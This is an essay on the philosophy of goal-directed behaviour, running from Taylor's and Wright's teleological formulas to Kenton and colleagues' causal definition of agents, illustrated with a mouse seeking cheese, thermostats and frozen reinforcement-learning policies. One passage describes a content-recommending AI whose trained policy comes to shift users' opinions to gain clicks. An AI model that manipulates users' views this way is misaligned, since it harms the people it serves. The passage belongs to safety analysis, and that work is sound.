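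In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), Charles Taylor held that behavior is purposive when it occurs because the goal requires it. On his account, a behavior *B* is directed at a goal *G* when the system and its surroundings are in a condition in which *B* must happen for *G* to come about, and *B* happens because they are in that condition.

"Requires" is too strict when there are several ways to reach a goal. If two tunnels lead to the cheese, the goal requires neither, yet a mouse that takes the left one is still after the cheese. Wright's version, which he worked out between 1968 and 1976, avoids this. A system does *B* for the sake of *G* if:

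1. *B* tends to bring about *G*, and
2. *B* occurs because it tends to bring about *G*.

Koons (1998), in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, credits both men with this two-part idea. In ordinary causation, one event leads to another, but here the fact that *B* leads to *G* is itself one of the causes of *B*.

The first condition excludes very little, since even a stone on a slope meets it by tending to reach the valley. The second excludes the rock in the pipe, because the rock reduces the flow but that effect does not explain how it got there.

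### A present fact in place of a future event

Suppose a mouse turns left and reaches the cheese a second later. On both formulas, the mouse turned left because turning left would lead to cheese, which was already true before it turned. The meal itself does not explain the turn, so the explanation still holds if a cat catches the mouse on the way. Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, calls such a fact an "instrumental property" of the animal, meaning that the animal is placed and built so that if it soon does *A*, it will shortly reach *G*. An animal whose goal is eating will climb when climbing would get it food and kill when killing would get it food.

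Nissen argues in *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior* that this does not remove the problem of backward causation. Ruth Millikan asked how the truth of a statement about what a thing does now could cause anything to be the case now. She would change the second condition to say that this instance of *B* occurs because *past* instances of *B* tended to bring about *G*. Koons replies that the tendency is a standing fact about how the world works, and that such facts can help explain present events.

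That reply gets the order of causes right, but it doesn't explain how a standing fact could affect a particular mouse. Bennett points out that no animal does everything that would achieve its goal. Someone could arrange to feed an animal if and only if it lay down and stood up three times in quick succession, and the animal would go hungry unless it had some way of finding this out. So the rule must be that the animal does *A* when it has the *information* that *A* would bring about *G*. Bennett says that the animal "registers" the fact, a word he chose to cover both human beliefs and simpler states. The causes are then ordinary ones, since cheese in the left tunnel leaves a smell or a memory that acts on the mouse.

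### Changing what the behavior does

Wright's formula suggests the counterfactual that *B* would not have occurred if it had not tended to bring about *G*. Charles Taylor's suggests that *B* would not have occurred if *G* had not required it.

An experimenter tests this by changing what the mouse's movements achieve, for instance by putting the cheese on the right from then on, rather than by pushing the mouse off course or starting it from another corner.

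The marble returns to the bottom of the bowl after someone pushes it, but it fails this test. If someone fixes a ring of wax halfway down the bowl, rolling inward no longer takes the marble to the bottom. The marble still rolls inward and stops against the wax, and it will do the same on the hundredth trial.

To test the counterfactual, the experimenter has to move the cheese for long enough that the mouse can discover the change. If someone moves it tonight and leaves no scent, the mouse will go left as usual. This does not show that it was not seeking cheese, because going left has usually led to cheese and the mouse has had no chance to learn otherwise. The experimenter also has to remove any other reason for going left. If the left tunnel also leads to water, for example, a thirsty mouse may keep using it after the cheese has gone, even though it used to go there for the cheese.

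The formula also explains why plugging the mousehole was the right experiment on Scheffler's cat. Crouching there could have led to cream, but the cat was not crouching there *because* crouching tends to lead to cream.

Goals that are never reached are less of a problem here than they were for the feedback analysis, because behavior that fails in one case can still be of a kind that tends to succeed. Opening drawers tends to turn up keys, even if the key someone is looking for is in the river. In *The Case Against Teleological Reductionism*, Wright (1968) argued against Braithwaite, whose definition requires that some possible conditions would lead to success, with the example of a fish struggling in a net that it can't escape given its position and the laws of nature. Wright's own formula can count the fish as trying to get free, provided that struggling frees fish often enough in other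 situations. It can't count anyone as trying to square the circle, because nothing tends to bring about the impossible. To include such attempts, one has to replace the tendency with the person's belief in it, which brings back Richard Taylor's account.

### The pinned stick and the leaking hose

Critics soon found things that satisfy Wright's conditions but have no purpose. A stick floating down a stream brushes against a rock, and the backwash it creates pins it there. Being pinned produces the backwash, and the stick stays pinned because of this effect. The stick also passes the counterfactual test, since it would drift away without the backwash. But it does not stay there in order to make one.

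Koons describes two similar cases. Ice in a rock crevice may keep the crevice open, which is why there is still ice in it. Fast water may keep a channel clear of silt that would otherwise slow the water. He thinks the same trouble arises for any stable arrangement in which an effect helps maintain its own cause.

In 1976 the philosopher Christopher Boorse described a hose that carries poisonous gas and springs a leak. A scientist notices the leak, but the gas knocks him out before he can repair it. The leak persists because it releases gas. If the hose had carried something harmless, he would have repaired it. Boorse was attacking Wright's parallel account of functions, which says that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. The example works equally well against the formula for behavior if we treat leaking as something the hose does.

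One reply is that Wright's formula is about why behavior *occurs*, while in both cases the effect explains only why something continues. The rubber split for reasons unrelated to the scientist, and the stick met the rock by chance. By contrast, a man may whistle by accident, find that it brings his dog, and whistle again the next day for that reason. The second whistle is a new event, whereas the hose still has the same split.

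This helps, but it depends on how one counts events. The gas from the hose can also be divided into one-second puffs, and each puff after the first few occurs partly because earlier ones disabled the scientist. A defender would need a reason to count whistles separately but puffs together, and the formula does not supply one.

Bennett's version is stronger because it covers every action within the animal's power. The animal performs whichever action would bring about the goal, provided the animal registers that it would. The hose doesn't fit this rule because it can only leak. If releasing the gas no longer kept repairers away but squirting it at the ceiling did, the hose would not start squirting it there.

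The stick is a slightly harder case because its drifting looks a little like trial and error. It takes up many positions and stays in whichever one pins it against the rock, and a rock of a different shape would hold it at a different angle. But being pinned does not change how the stick moves afterward. If someone pulls it free and returns it upstream, it drifts just as it did before, whereas a mouse that has found the cheese on the right goes there more directly the next time.

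### What "because" may cover

The comparison with the mouse suggests limiting the ways in which an effect may explain behavior, perhaps to learning. The psychologist B. F. Skinner called operant behavior, which becomes more or less frequent depending on its past consequences, "essentially the field of purpose". In *Explanation, Teleology, and Operant Behaviorism*, Ringen finds that Charles Taylor's analysis gives this claim some support, though fairly restricted.

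The criterion should allow for natural selection and knowledge as well as learning. A bird that has never migrated flies south in its first autumn, and if its flight has a purpose, the explanation is natural selection among its ancestors. Knowledge can give behavior a purpose without any history of success. Someone who works out that a rake would reach a kite caught in a tree uses the rake for that purpose the first time, before it has worked for anybody. Koons raises this objection to Millikan's account of functions, on which a newly designed device has no function until its success leads people to make copies.

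Requiring learning, selection or knowledge excludes the stick and the hose but raises other problems. Bedau imagined crystals that undergo natural selection in a lifeless world, where nothing seems to happen for the sake of anything else. Knowledge of what an act will achieve is, like the desires in Richard Taylor's account, already directed at an outcome. Selection may also include the choices of a device's designers. Torpedoes turn toward noise because engineers found that such turns lead to hits, and a clock's hands likewise turn because people wanted to know the time. If the engineers' reasons count, the formula attributes a goal to the clock as well as the torpedo. If only effects that the device itself can register count, the torpedo doesn't qualify either, because one with its rudder connected backward would steer away from every ship it detected and never correct the mistake.

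Another proposal keeps the self-maintaining loop but requires it to run through a complex, organized system. Some philosophers of biology define functions this way, so that a part has a function if it contributes to the system and thereby to its own persistence. *Against Organizational Functions* (Garson 2017) argues that these theories still attribute functions to too many things, and that three attempts to solve this problem fail.

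Andrew Woodfield thought the missing element was welfare, since ice and flowing water have none. Koons cites a case from Alvin Plantinga that seems to support Woodfield. A murderous regime introduces a gene that damages eyesight into a population it hates, and kills everyone who lacks the gene. The gene is now common because it damages eyesight, but damaging eyesight hardly seems to be its function. The case is weaker evidence about behavior than it seems, though, because the regime is acting purposively and its purpose is to do harm. Anyone who requires that the outcome benefit somebody would have to explain why the regime's own actions still count as purposive.

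Koons looks for a less mysterious substitute for welfare. He says a thing has a good of its own when most of its functions support one another and this mutual support helps explain why things of its kind exist. The damaging gene fails this test because it conflicts with nearly everything else in the body. The account is plausible for organs but less suited to single actions, since a person can do something on purpose that disrupts the rest of his life.

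### Can an observer see it?

Charles Taylor and Wright held that their formulas refer only to what can be observed. An observer can see that the left tunnel is the way to the cheese, that the mouse takes that tunnel, and that the mouse changes tunnels when the cheese moves.

Wright also concluded that a purposive system need not be deterministic. Braithwaite and Nagel had both required that the system's state and surroundings fix what it does next. But if a quantum device randomly selects one of several routes around an obstacle, no causal law settles which route the system takes, yet the system still gets around the obstacle and heads for its goal. Wright accepted that every purposive system ever found may in fact be deterministic, but he held that calling a system purposive does not imply that it is.

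The random device shows that no mechanism has to fix the exact path, but some mechanism must still reject the routes that lead nowhere.

*Kathy Wilkes, Teleology, and the Explanation of Behaviour* (Noble, 2022) recalls a 1967 exchange between the physiologist Denis Noble and Charles Taylor. Taylor's position seemed to require that behavior could differ without a corresponding difference in the nervous system, which Noble found hard to accept. Taylor answered that he didn't need this claim. Each piece of behavior might have its own neural event, and yet the series of behaviors might make sense while the series of neural events looked disordered. A mouse may run, climb or swim to the cheese, using different muscles each time, but the three behaviors share the same result. Noble replied that the dispute was then about concepts and no longer about evidence.

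He was partly right. If both sides agree on which neural event goes with which movement, measuring more neurons will not show which side is right. But an experiment can test whether the pattern extends to new cases, for example by flooding the tunnel to see whether the mouse swims.

In 1968, the philosopher D. H. Mellor accused Charles Taylor of two fallacies, and Minton (1975) discussed Taylor and Wright together as proposing an "empiricist teleology". The remaining question was whether the word "because" in the formulas commits anyone who uses them to a hidden mechanism.

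Bennett offers a test for when to keep an explanation by goals. Suppose an animal reliably avoids leopards. If one simple rule covers every case, such as that the animal makes a certain movement whenever it meets a certain chemical smell, we should stop saying that it is trying to escape from leopards. To find out, we can give the animal evidence of leopards other than the smell and put it in places where only a different movement would save it, perhaps allowing it several trials to learn. If it still gets away, the explanation by goals covers cases that the simple rule does not.

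This experiment requires no dissection, so it supports Taylor and Wright's view of what an observer needs to know. It is also demanding. By Bennett's standard, a torpedo that always turns toward the louder side loses its goal as soon as somebody discovers that simple rule. It would be strange for a torpedo to lose its goal because of a discovery, so it makes more sense to say that it never had a goal of the kind Bennett means.

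It can be hard to tell whether the mouse has registered a change. If it keeps going left after the cheese has moved, it may never have been seeking cheese, or it may not have found out about the move. Anyone could defend the hypothesis that it seeks cheese by always choosing the second explanation. The remedy is to test separately what the mouse can find out. If it learns within ten trials that its water has moved from one tunnel to the other, but fails to change tunnels after a hundred trials with the cheese, ignorance is a poor explanation for its failure to switch.

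## Agents defined by how their policies would adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues gave an exact mathematical form to an idea close to Wright's. They define an agent as a system whose policy would change if its actions had different effects. Their main example is also a mouse that changes sides when its cheese moves. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent too, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock in the pipe is not an agent, because its size would not change if the pipe were wider.

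The firm has to find out about its customers before it can respond. The wording of the definition in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) makes this explicit by requiring the system to be aware of the change. It is awkward to require awareness before establishing that a system is an agent, and the formal version instead requires an opportunity to learn.

### A causal model of the mouse

The mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and steers left or right. The floor is icy, so it sometimes slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on one of the two sides.

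A structural causal model describes a situation like this with variables and equations. Each equation gives the value of one variable in terms of its direct causes and an element of chance. Here three variables are enough:

- *D* is the side toward which the mouse steers.
- *X* is the side on which it ends up.
- *U* is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it does not.

One equation makes *X* equal to *D* unless the mouse slips, and another makes *U* equal to 1 if *X* is the side with the cheese. Drawing an arrow from each direct cause to its effect gives the chain *D* → *X* → *U*. An intervention in such a model replaces one equation and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, someone might lift the mouse onto the right-hand square, or salt the floor so that the mouse slips less.

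Nothing in the chain represents the mouse's policy, so Kenton and colleagues added a second layer of variables. They adapted a framework for situations with several decision-makers from *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023). Each original variable gets one mechanism variable, which determines how the original variable depends on its causes. For *X*, this is *p*, the probability that the mouse ends up where it steers. For *U*, it is *q*, the probability that the cheese is on the right. For *D*, it is the mouse's decision rule, which here is only a choice of side because the mouse sees nothing before it moves.

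Mechanism variables can affect one another. If the mouse adopts a different rule when the floor gets icier, an arrow runs from *p* to the rule. Researchers who study causation commonly assume that no such arrows exist. For example, altitude affects air temperature by the same physics whether a country is mountainous or flat. Kenton and colleagues gave up this assumption because it fails where there are agents. In the rock example, widening the pipe changes the mechanism variable for how the flow depends on the rock's size, but no arrow runs from that variable to whatever fixed the rock's size.

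### Changes the mouse can learn about

Hammond and colleagues distinguish interventions made before an agent settles on its policy from those made afterward. An agent can take a pre-policy intervention into account. After a post-policy intervention, it keeps following its old policy, even if that policy has become a bad one. In a model with mechanism variables, a pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism and a post-policy intervention changes one of the original variables.

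Repeated trials give this distinction a practical meaning. Suppose an experimenter puts the mouse in the three squares every day, and the mouse can learn only from earlier days. Changing *q* then means changing the odds of where the cheese is placed from that day on. The experimenter waits until the mouse's behavior stops changing and then records its rule. Moving the cheese on one later day is a post-policy intervention, and the mouse cannot adjust to it. Being aware of a change therefore requires only that the mouse has had time to learn about it, though measuring the mouse's rule exactly would take infinitely many trials. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the framework to several agents, each of which may learn of different changes.

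An arrow from the cheese's location to the mouse's rule for steering may look like backward causation, since the mouse steers first and finds the cheese later. Kenton and colleagues explain how such an arrow arises, using the example of a player who repeatedly chooses among slot machines. The machine's odds affect the payout in the first round, and that payout affects the player's rule for choosing in the second. These arrows all run forward in time. If we leave out the details of the first round, merge the odds from both rounds into one variable, and merge the rules into another, we get a direct arrow from the odds to the rule.

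This example also bears on the serious objection that nothing in the formalism determines which variables are mechanisms. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that the mouse can be described with or without mechanism variables. The two descriptions are essentially the same causal model, but the procedure finds an agent only in the one with mechanism variables. Ryan Carey had raised a similar problem in a comment on the post in which Kenton and colleagues announced their paper, noting that a physical system does not come with its variables already sorted into mechanisms and non-mechanisms. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, replied that repetition sorts them naturally, as it does for the slot machines, where the odds carry over from round to round but the payout is new each time.

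Everitt's reply works well for a mouse in a laboratory, but less well for a general who decides once in his life whether to surrender. Roman Leventov, commenting on another copy of Kenton and colleagues' post, added that people can change their policy in response to a single event, so a policy may not stay fixed even within one round. The experimenter could shorten the rounds, but would first have to know something about how fast the system learns.

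### When the mouse should change sides

Steering right leads to cheese in two ways. Either the mouse does not slip and the cheese is on the right, or it slips and the cheese is on the left. The probabilities of finding cheese are therefore

steering right: *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)
steering left: *p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*.

Kenton and colleagues set *p* = 0.75 and *q* = 0.9. Steering right then succeeds with probability 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70, and steering left with probability 0.075 + 0.225 = 0.30. The table gives the results for other values.

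| *p* | *q* | Cheese if it steers right | Cheese if it steers left | Better side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Neither |

Moving most of the cheese to the left reverses the best choice. So does making the floor so slippery that the mouse usually ends up opposite to where it steers. Doing both restores the original choice. The reason is easy to see if we subtract the probability for left from the probability for right, which gives

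(2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1).

The mouse should steer right when this product is positive and left when it is negative.

An experimenter who tried only changes like those in the last two rows could miss an agent. Reducing *q* from 0.9 to 0.6 makes the cheese much harder to find, but right is still the better side, so a mouse that keeps steering right may still care about cheese. If *q* is 0.5, no change in the ice gives the mouse a reason to change its rule.

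### What the mouse wants and what it only uses

An informed mouse responds to both the ice and the location of the cheese. We would still say that it wants the cheese and cares about its own position only as a way of getting the cheese. To test whether the mouse cares about a variable for its own sake or only as a means, the experimenter can cut the variable off from its effects and see whether the mouse still responds to changes in how the variable is determined.

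For position, this means making the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, perhaps by feeding it on nine days out of ten wherever it goes. Once the mouse has learned this, the ice gives it no reason to change its rule, so its position was only a means. The cheese has no further effects in this model. There is nothing to cut, and the mouse's response to *q* remains. If we add the mouse's paw prints to the model, the possible results are these:

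| Variable | Does the rule respond to changes in how it comes about? | Does the response remain once the variable has no further effects? | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | Yes | Yes | Wanted for itself |
| Position | Yes | No | A means |
| Paw prints | No | No | A side effect |

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) uses a related test to define intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good if it also guaranteed that outcome. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would not start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He does not intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to burn anyway. The definition also counts means as intended. A robot sent to fetch coffee intends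 to get the beans, because it could skip that step if the beans were certain to arrive.

Sometimes no single outcome is enough to explain an action. Ward and colleagues imagine a donor who gives money to help people, to look good and to save tax, but who wouldn't give for any one of these benefits alone. If only the tax saving were guaranteed whether or not the donor gave, giving might still be better than keeping the money. They therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would make keeping the money just as good as giving it.

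Kenton and colleagues use another cutting test to distinguish a decision from something that merely depends on its surroundings. This time the experimenter cuts the link between the action and its effects, for instance by carrying the mouse to a side chosen by coin toss, whichever way it steers. Moving the cheese now gives the mouse no reason to change its rule. If the mouse stops responding to *q*, it had been responding because its steering made a difference. A mouse would fail the test if it kept turning toward wherever the cheese usually was, long after it could have learned that steering had no effect.

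This test also excludes Boorse's leaking hose, which satisfied Wright's formula because the escaping gas knocked out the scientist who would have repaired it. Suppose someone pipes the gas outdoors and decides separately whether to give the scientist a sleeping pill. The leak continues if he is asleep and ends if he is awake to repair it. The leak still depends on his condition even though it no longer affects that condition, so the hose, unlike the mouse, fails the test.

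Kenton and colleagues call an arrow between two mechanisms terminal if it remains after at least one way of cutting the supposed goal off from its effects and disappears under every way of cutting the action off from its effects. In the mouse model, the arrow from *q* to the rule is terminal, but the arrow from *p* is not.

### Recovering the agent from experiments

The procedure for discovering agents consists of two algorithms. The first produces a causal diagram from experimental results:

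1. Choose two variables, hold all the others fixed, and vary one of the two. If the other changes, draw an arrow to it. Try different fixed values for the remaining variables, and repeat this for every pair in both directions.
2. Apply the cutting tests to each arrow between mechanisms, and mark the terminal ones.

The second algorithm needs no further experiments, because it works from the diagram:

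3. If a terminal arrow enters a variable's mechanism, label that variable a decision. If a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism, label the variable a utility, meaning something an agent values.
4. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them, directly or through other variables.

The mouse model has three original variables and three mechanisms, so the procedure checks 30 ordered pairs. It finds one terminal arrow, from *q* to the rule, and therefore labels *D* a decision, *U* a utility, and *X* neither. When no arrows run between mechanisms, the procedure finds no agents and returns an ordinary causal diagram.

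The diagram does not show whether the mouse seeks cheese or avoids it. A mouse that hated cheese would change its rule at the same values of *p* and *q*, but in the opposite direction, so the arrows would be the same. To tell the two mice apart, the experimenter has to look at which way each one turns.

One of the paper's examples is a type of AI system that learns from rewards. It has an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that estimates how much reward each action will bring. In the model, the actor values a high estimate for the action it chooses, and the critic values accurate estimates. If an experimenter changes how actions affect the world but holds the critic's rule fixed, the actor's rule stays the same. The critic's own rule changes when it is free to adapt. The terminal arrows form two unconnected groups, so the procedure identifies two agents.

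Kenton and colleagues also used mechanism arrows to question an earlier safety analysis of a system that recommends online content. The system maximizes the number of clicks that a model of the user predicts, and the earlier analysis concluded that it had no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if engineers build the model from past clicks, a change in how recommendations affect people's opinions will change the predictions, and through them the system's policy. Because the policy adapts in this way, Kenton and colleagues count its effect on opinions as goal-directed rather than incidental. The earlier analysis probably assumed a different way of predicting clicks, but its diagram lacked the mechanism variables that would have shown the difference.

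### The theorem and what it assumes

Kenton and colleagues proved that, under five assumptions, the procedure recovers the correct diagram. It then labels every decision and utility correctly and assigns each to the right agent. In plain words, the assumptions are:

1. Each agent has at least one decision and one utility. Causal paths from its decisions to its utilities join them into a single group, separate from every other agent's group.
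2. Whatever the experimenter changes, each agent can take the change into account, and it makes the best choice in every situation, given what the others do.
3. When several rules are equally good, an agent always picks among them in the same fixed order.
4. Terminal arrows enter only the mechanisms of decisions.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its direct causes in any definite way.

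The mouse example illustrates the proof. The experimenter makes the floor safe, so that *p* = 1. A mouse that chooses optimally then steers right if the cheese is always on the right and left if it is always on the left, which reveals the arrow from *q* to its rule. In a longer chain, the experimenter would make each variable copy the one before it, so that the decision alone settled the outcome. If steering has no effect, all rules are equally good, and the fixed order keeps the mouse from switching between them. The arrow therefore passes both cutting tests.

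The theorem also states that the procedure never labels anything else a decision. This follows almost immediately from the assumption about terminal arrows.

The requirement of separate groups excludes some ordinary situations. When a person and a robot assistant value the same outcome, the procedure identifies only one agent. It can also miss an agent. Suppose Ann's choice affects Bob's payoff but not her own, and her payoff depends on what Bob does. Ann could still influence her payoff if Bob's policy responded to hers, but the optimality assumption rules out her planning around that, so the procedure labels her choice as chance.

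The definition requires only that a policy adapt, not that it make the best choice or break ties consistently. Those are already features of a rational agent, so including them would make the definition nearly circular: agents would be things that behave like rational agents. Without them, an experimenter can apply the procedure to a mouse, a rock or a thermostat without assuming that it is rational. Hammond and colleagues' framework is similarly permissive and allows decision-makers who act at random or choose whatever is worst for them.

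A sluggish mouse might keep steering right until *q* falls below 0.2. With *p* at 0.75, it should switch sides at *q* = 0.5, so it violates the optimality assumption. The procedure still detects the decision because the mouse's rule differs between *q* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1. The rationality assumptions therefore limit the theorem but don't make the definition circular.

Kenton and colleagues also give weaker conditions under which the procedure finds an agent's decision. The model must include something the agent values or a means to it, and this must matter enough to shape the agent's behavior. The experimenter must be able to make changes that alter the agent's best policy, and the agent must be able to respond to them. But under these conditions the procedure may also wrongly label other things as decisions.

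If an agent is whatever passes the tests, nothing that passes them can be a false alarm. Recognizing a false alarm requires a separate account of agents, and the theorem uses one from decision theory. The proof shows that the procedure classifies systems the same way decision theory does when decision theory already describes them. It gives much less reason to trust the procedure's classification of a system that nobody yet knows how to classify.

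*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) objects instead that accounts of this kind model agents from outside and do not explain how a system initiates an act. This is true of the causal definition, but it is a defect only if a criterion of agency must also explain how agents work. The definition's tests can show that the mouse's rule depends on where the cheese usually is, but not what happens in the mouse's brain when it sets off.

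### Adaptation compared with compression

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already proposed a formal test of whether a system's behavior is better described as that of a device or an agent. A device description gives the system's output for each input. An agent description names a goal and supposes that the system usually does whatever serves it best. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground does not explain why its path is a parabola, so the stone is better described as a device. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, includes a network that chooses moves using a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, and saying that the network wants to win is much simpler than listing them. A thermostat is a borderline case because the two descriptions are about equally simple.

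Orseau and colleagues start by giving the two kinds of description equal probability and then apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behavior) = P(behavior | agent) / [P(behavior | agent) + P(behavior | device)].

In the ideal version of the method, a description's weight halves with each extra bit of length, so short descriptions count for much more than long ones. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues treat the method as a test of how far a goal can compress a record of behavior.

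In a demonstration, a triangle moved around a grid containing walls and four colored balloons. The device descriptions made each move depend on the previous move and on what was directly ahead. The agent descriptions had the triangle heading for one of the balloons, with some mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the method classified it as a device with near certainty. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the probability that it was a device fell to about 1 in 1,000. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, rather than the minimum 36, because that balloon was hard to reach by accident. Random movement fitted both kinds of description badly, but the method still gave a 92% probability that the triangle was a device.

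Kenton and colleagues raise two objections. One is that there is little to compress when a system has few options. "Steer right" is already about as short as a description can be, so mentioning cheese cannot make it shorter. Orseau and colleagues could reply that a longer record would help if the cheese changed sides often enough, since a description in terms of cheese would then predict the mouse's turns better than a fixed habit would. This is reasonable, but it depends on the world happening to vary in the right way, or on an experimenter making it vary.

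The other objection is that compression depends only on what a system actually does, so it may classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. The rock is not the best example, because "it stays where it is" is a very short device description. The objection is stronger for a mouse whose cheese has always been on the right. Its past behavior fits a love of cheese and a habit of turning right equally well, and moving the cheese would distinguish them. MacDermott and colleagues, whose measure also depends on predicting behavior, accept that interventions may help to separate true goals from goals that merely fit past behavior.

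Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases. Under the causal definition, by contrast, experiments determine whether a system is an agent once someone has chosen the variables, although, as *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) emphasizes, that choice can determine whether there is an agent to find. The two approaches disagree most clearly about AlphaGo's network. Orseau and colleagues use it as an example of a system that people are strongly inclined to describe in terms of goals. But after training, the network would choose the same moves even if someone reversed the rule for winning, so it is not an agent on its own under the causal definition.

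## Hard cases: thermostats, frozen policies and training

Like AlphaGo's trained network, a thermostat follows a fixed rule, so it fails the causal definition. Suppose a room is at 18 degrees, the thermostat is set to 20, and an electrician has rewired the heater so that switching it on cools the room. The thermostat switches the heater on and leaves it on as the temperature falls to 17, 16 and then 15 degrees.

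The error still controls the switch after the rewiring, but each correction now makes the error larger. This is positive feedback, so the 1943 criterion doesn't count the rewired system as aiming at 20 degrees either. The two criteria disagree about the ordinary thermostat. Its behavior is purposive by the feedback criterion, because an error signal brings the room back to 20 degrees, but it is not an agent by the causal definition, because the rewiring shows that it would follow the same rule whatever the heater did.

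A thermostat does adapt in the sense that its behavior changes with its readings, which makes this disagreement easy to miss. *Feedback is central to agency* groups it with a car that steers by its sensors, not with a car that follows a fixed list of turns. But the causal definition requires the rule itself to change, and the thermostat's rule, "on below 20, off above", stays the same.

A thermostat would meet the criterion of counterfactual adaptation if it recorded whether the room got warmer or colder after the heater came on, and reversed its rule after three results in the wrong direction. This addition matters in practice, although it takes only a few lines of code and may seem too little to turn a device into an agent. If the heater started cooling the house, an ordinary thermostat would keep running it until the pipes froze.

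The cleverer device has limits too. If the heater took two days to affect the room, a record of the first half hour would mislead it. For any learning system, an experimenter can probably find a change that defeats its learning method, so it makes sense to specify which changes a system adapts to. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree and propose measuring how fast a system adapts, how well, and to which changes.

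### The thermostat and its designers

Kenton and colleagues add that the designers would probably have built a different thermostat if they had known the heater would cool the room. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They admit that including the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

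One objection is that treating a thermostat and its creation process together as an agent puts the agency in the wrong place. Roman Leventov, commenting on Kenton and colleagues' post, wrote that most readers think of agents as physical systems, and that this combination is a very odd one. It spans years and includes an engineering department, and only the designers can adapt on their own.

The clock makes the objection stronger, because the clockmaker would have arranged the gears differently if they had turned the hands backward, so a clock together with its maker is an agent too. Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar case where a designer's blueprint determines how a thermometer turns out, and the thermometer determines whether the reading is correct. When the model includes all three variables, their procedure labels the blueprint a decision. When the model leaves out the blueprint,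 the procedure labels the thermometer itself a decision aimed at correct readings, because people would have made a different thermometer if they measured temperature on another scale. Kenton and colleagues find this reasonable, since somebody did decide to make that kind of thermometer, but the designer made that decision, not the thermometer.

Tom Everitt defended the idea of inherited agency in the comments on Kenton and colleagues' announcement. Ryan Carey had asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant's decision to fight comes from a representation of a desire to save its queen. Everitt replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, just as the thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. He said the same of the ant. He also suggested a separate category of "proper agents",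 which are agents in themselves. Humans would qualify because they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but the ant probably would not.

Everitt is right that nobody could explain why so many houses have thermostats without mentioning people who wanted warm rooms. But the word "inherits" suggests that the thermostat now has what its designers had, when it has only a fixed rule suited to the heater they expected. If lightning fused scraps of metal into a working thermostat, it would control a room just as well and would have inherited nothing. Accepting a category of proper agents concedes most of the objection. The category also fits Jonas's distinction between having a purpose and carrying one out, since the designers are agents and the thermostat carries out their purpose.

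### Training and frozen policies

The same question arises in reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to get more reward. Engineers often stop training once the policy works well enough, and then use the frozen policy. Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but say the frozen policy generally is not one.

Suppose a robot mouse trains on the three icy squares, with the cheese on the right nine times in ten. It learns to steer right and gets the cheese 70% of the time. The engineers freeze its policy, then someone starts putting the cheese mostly on the left. The robot still steers right, and its success rate falls to 30%. If the engineers train it again with the new odds, it learns to steer left and its success rate returns to 70%.

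Including the training process as part of the system is easier to justify than including the thermostat's designers, because training directly changes the robot's policy and the engineers can resume it. But including it can still lead to wrong predictions. Someone who assumed that the frozen robot had the goal it was trained for would expect it to go left after the cheese moved.

Kenton and colleagues argue that for detecting goal-directed behavior, the relevant notion of agency often includes the process that created the system, such as training. For example, training makes a recommendation system's policy depend on how people's opinions respond to it. Training therefore helps explain what a frozen policy does, but predicting what the policy will do after a further change requires testing the policy itself.

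### What "aware" requires

If "aware" in the informal definition means having a belief, the definition depends on a mental notion, as Richard Taylor's did. Repeated trials avoid this problem for the mouse, which only needs time to learn.

But repeated trials don't cover every case. Kenton and colleagues point out that a person who is told about a change can adapt before the first trial. The thermostat's designers could learn about the heater from a wiring diagram. Evolution isn't aware of anything, but new effects can still change which rules survive. In each case, either information about the new effects reaches whatever sets the rule, or the effects themselves select among rules. This condition doesn't refer to mental states, but it is broad, so an experimenter has to say which route the test allows.

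Exposure must also come in a form that the system can use. Showing a mouse a wiring diagram would not test whether it wants cheese. Running a thermostat with a rewired heater for ten years is a fair test, and if its rule is the same at the end, lack of time is not the reason.

The verdict therefore depends on how long the test lasts and what can happen during it. MacDermott and colleagues use Daniel Dennett's distinction between agents that adapt by evolution, by experience, by planning and by learning from others. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may evolve warmer fur over many generations. The table shows roughly how the verdicts vary.

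| System | Adapts when someone describes the change | Adapts after many trials | Adapts through redesign, retraining or evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock in the pipe | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | No | Yes |
| Frozen robot mouse | No | No | Yes |
| Living mouse | No | Yes | Yes |
| Person | Yes | Yes | Yes |

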